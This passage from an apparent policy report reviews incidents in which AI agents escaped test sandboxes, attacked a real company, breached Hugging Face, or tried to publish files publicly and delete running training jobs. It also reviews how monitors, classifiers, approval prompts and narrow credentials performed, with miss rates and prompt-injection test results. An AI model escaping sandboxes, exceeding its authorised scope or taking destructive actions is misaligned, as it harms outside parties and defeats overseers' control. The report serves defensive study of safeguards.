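Anthropic ran its safeguards on the records of three of its four incidents, those involving Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and its unreleased research model. These tests can show whether a safeguard would have raised an alarm or blocked an action, but only partly what the model would have done next.

After the incidents, Anthropic built a live monitor that checks for attempts to probe or leave a sandbox and blocks them before they run. It reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

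The cyber classifiers that come with Claude Fable 5 would also have stopped all three incidents, but they would have stopped the exercises too. They reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40 per cent of turns in each record, including many before the model reached the internet. That is reassuring about customers who use the protected model, but evaluators have to switch the classifiers off.

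The filter in Claude Code's auto mode judges each proposed action separately. Anthropic concluded that it would have stopped two of the three incidents. It would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's. In a small number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped targeting the real company after a block. Mythos 5 often tried something similar, which the filter also blocked. Anthropic didn't run enough replays to establish how often Mythos 5 would eventually have succeeded.

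Anthropic's monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning and actions after a run, caught two of the three cases. It missed the Mythos 5 case, which Anthropic considers the most worrying.

OpenAI carried out a similar exercise and found that its customer safeguards would have flagged the agents' work on the hacking test as unsafe. It also tried auto-review, a Codex option in which another model checks tool calls that need extra permissions. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI checked.

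Both companies were testing their own safeguards on cases they already knew. Anthropic's live monitor ought to catch the incidents that led the company to build it. The tests also don't cover PocketOS, whose agent ran in another company's product. A few examples from inside Anthropic are closer to that case. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Another tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of programs and to delete training jobs that were still running. The filter blocked both. Anthropic chose these examples, so they can't show how often the filter fails.

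Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones, which Anthropic used to strengthen the filter. For a better test, Apollo then tried a separate set that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened filter caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary work could be quite different.

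Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, which played no known part in the four cases. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's auto-review mode. The average success rate against the Claude models was still only 0.09 per cent with Claude Code's permission checks switched off, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

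### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI removed the shared package store from its research environment and stopped using the research model that had done most of the damage. High-risk agents now have to run in virtual machines, with separate network barriers around the sandbox and around the wider group of computers. They can't reach the live internet, even through another service. If agents break through one barrier, as they did twice through the store, the other should still contain them.

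OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training runs and tests. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts reach someone at any hour. It claims this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents had been discussing their plans on the message board for days. But the company had already received an alert in June and let the test continue.

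The new instructions to staff may therefore matter as much as the monitor. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The June alert was genuine, so this rule would have required a pause unless the staff had treated an expected test as a false alarm. OpenAI is also working on a system that stops a test automatically when nobody responds.

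Anthropic admitted on 31 August that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused its cybersecurity tests and some of its training, and moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger sandboxes. Its live monitor now blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. A search of recent internal tests found several configuration errors that models had used, though none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

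Outside organisations that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards now have to accept several conditions, which Anthropic also follows itself:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the tester checks this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of scope.
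- Before the evaluation, the tester has the model look for ways out of the sandbox under close supervision, and confirms that the exercise has a solution.
- The prompt lists the permitted targets and actions. It tells the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is no internet.
- A monitor that knows the scope watches the run, and ends it and alerts a person if the model goes outside.

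Most of these conditions correspond to a known failure, such as the false statement about internet access or the targets that became unreachable. The list omits checking fictional company names against real ones. That check would have helped in the Opus 4.7 case, although a sealed sandbox makes a name overlap much less dangerous.

The conditions don't apply to customers who use models with normal safeguards. Anthropic was preparing separate guidance for organisations with access to Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) advises any security team that tests agents to apply similar isolation and live monitoring, and to give the agents as little access as possible.

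No outsider has published a check of whether these repairs work, and the review by Wijk and colleagues did not cover the question. A regulator could check fairly easily, because an inspector can try to reach the internet from a sandbox or set off an alarm and time the response.

### Narrow credentials in practice

To apply least privilege, PocketOS needed a token limited to one kind of action. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes mainly limit where they work, not what they can do there. If the web addresses that PocketOS wanted to manage belonged to the live service, even a token restricted to the live environment might have been able to delete the live database. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway was reassessing how finely its tokens divide permissions.

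No study has compared intrusions by agents with broad and narrow credentials. The closest evidence is in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 207 involved actual harm or a demonstrated attack. In 42 per cent of those 207, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files, personal files or secrets. Confining the agent to the project folder could have prevented at most that 42 per cent. In the rest, the agent damaged files it probably needed for its work.

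The reports come from places where people complain, such as bug trackers and social media, so they can't show how often agents do damage. They do show why operators resist tight limits. Sandboxes blocked legitimate tests and builds, and some users turned the sandbox off after repeated requests to run commands outside it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring.

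Many operators set some limits anyway. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. In that survey, 53 per cent said they restricted their agents' access, but only 20 per cent said they logged or audited what the agents did. The sample wasn't representative, and it probably overstates how careful ordinary offices are, since most respondents knew how to program. Voluntary advice on logs would have to change most of these developers' habits before it could help an affected organisation trace an intrusion.

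### Human approval in practice

Anthropic and others use the term "approval fatigue" for the habit of clicking "allow" without reading the request. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of requests, though most of these are probably harmless.

An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. During each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, whereas the auto mode filter blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

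The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than PocketOS did. Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. It published another comparison, drawn from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. But users had mostly chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

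Independent research supports the finding on fatigue, though not the exact numbers. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 per cent of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61 per cent did. The figure was 70 per cent among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43 per cent among the others. Differences in how much they used agents didn't explain that gap, so publicity about intrusions evidently doesn't make people read permission requests.

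Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn tool makers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The participants explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task. Rules they wrote in advance stopped even fewer of these actions than approving actions one at a time or having another model review them.

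Part of the difficulty is that attentive reviewers disagree about how risky an action is. For *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people labelled 125 agent actions by risk, and their agreement scored 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A law that requires approval for "risky" actions would leave the person who configures the agent to decide much of what counts as risky. A list of specific actions, such as deleting a database or publishing a package, would be easier to apply.

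Approval may work better against a long intrusion than against a single mistake, because the reviewer has more chances to refuse. Opus 4.7 took dozens of actions against the real company, whereas PocketOS lost its database to one request. If each decision were independent, a reviewer who refuses 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands would have a 77 per cent chance of refusing at least one out of ten. Real decisions aren't independent, though, and a reviewer who had accepted the company as part of the exercise would probably have gone on approving attacks on it.

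People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, against 3 per cent of its permission requests. Many of the rejected plans may be badly designed rather than dangerous, but users are at least reading them. This gives some support to NIST's idea of a "flight plan", and to asking for approval rarely, at points where the answer matters.

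Another approach is to make mistakes reversible. Railway's 48-hour delay wouldn't have stopped PocketOS's agent from requesting the deletion, but PocketOS could have cancelled it. Railway restored the data from backups it keeps off site in case a data centre fails. Many victims have no such backup. Of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the harm was recoverable, 40 per cent involved some permanent loss.

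Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them and lets the agent undo its own changes. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as they did without the file system and interrupted the user less.

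The office manager in the invoice example could use such a system to review a day's changes in a few minutes. But the system would protect only the practice's own files. Once the agent has signed in to the hotel group's website or sent a password to a stranger, the practice can't undo that, so it would still need narrow credentials or advance approval for actions on other people's systems.
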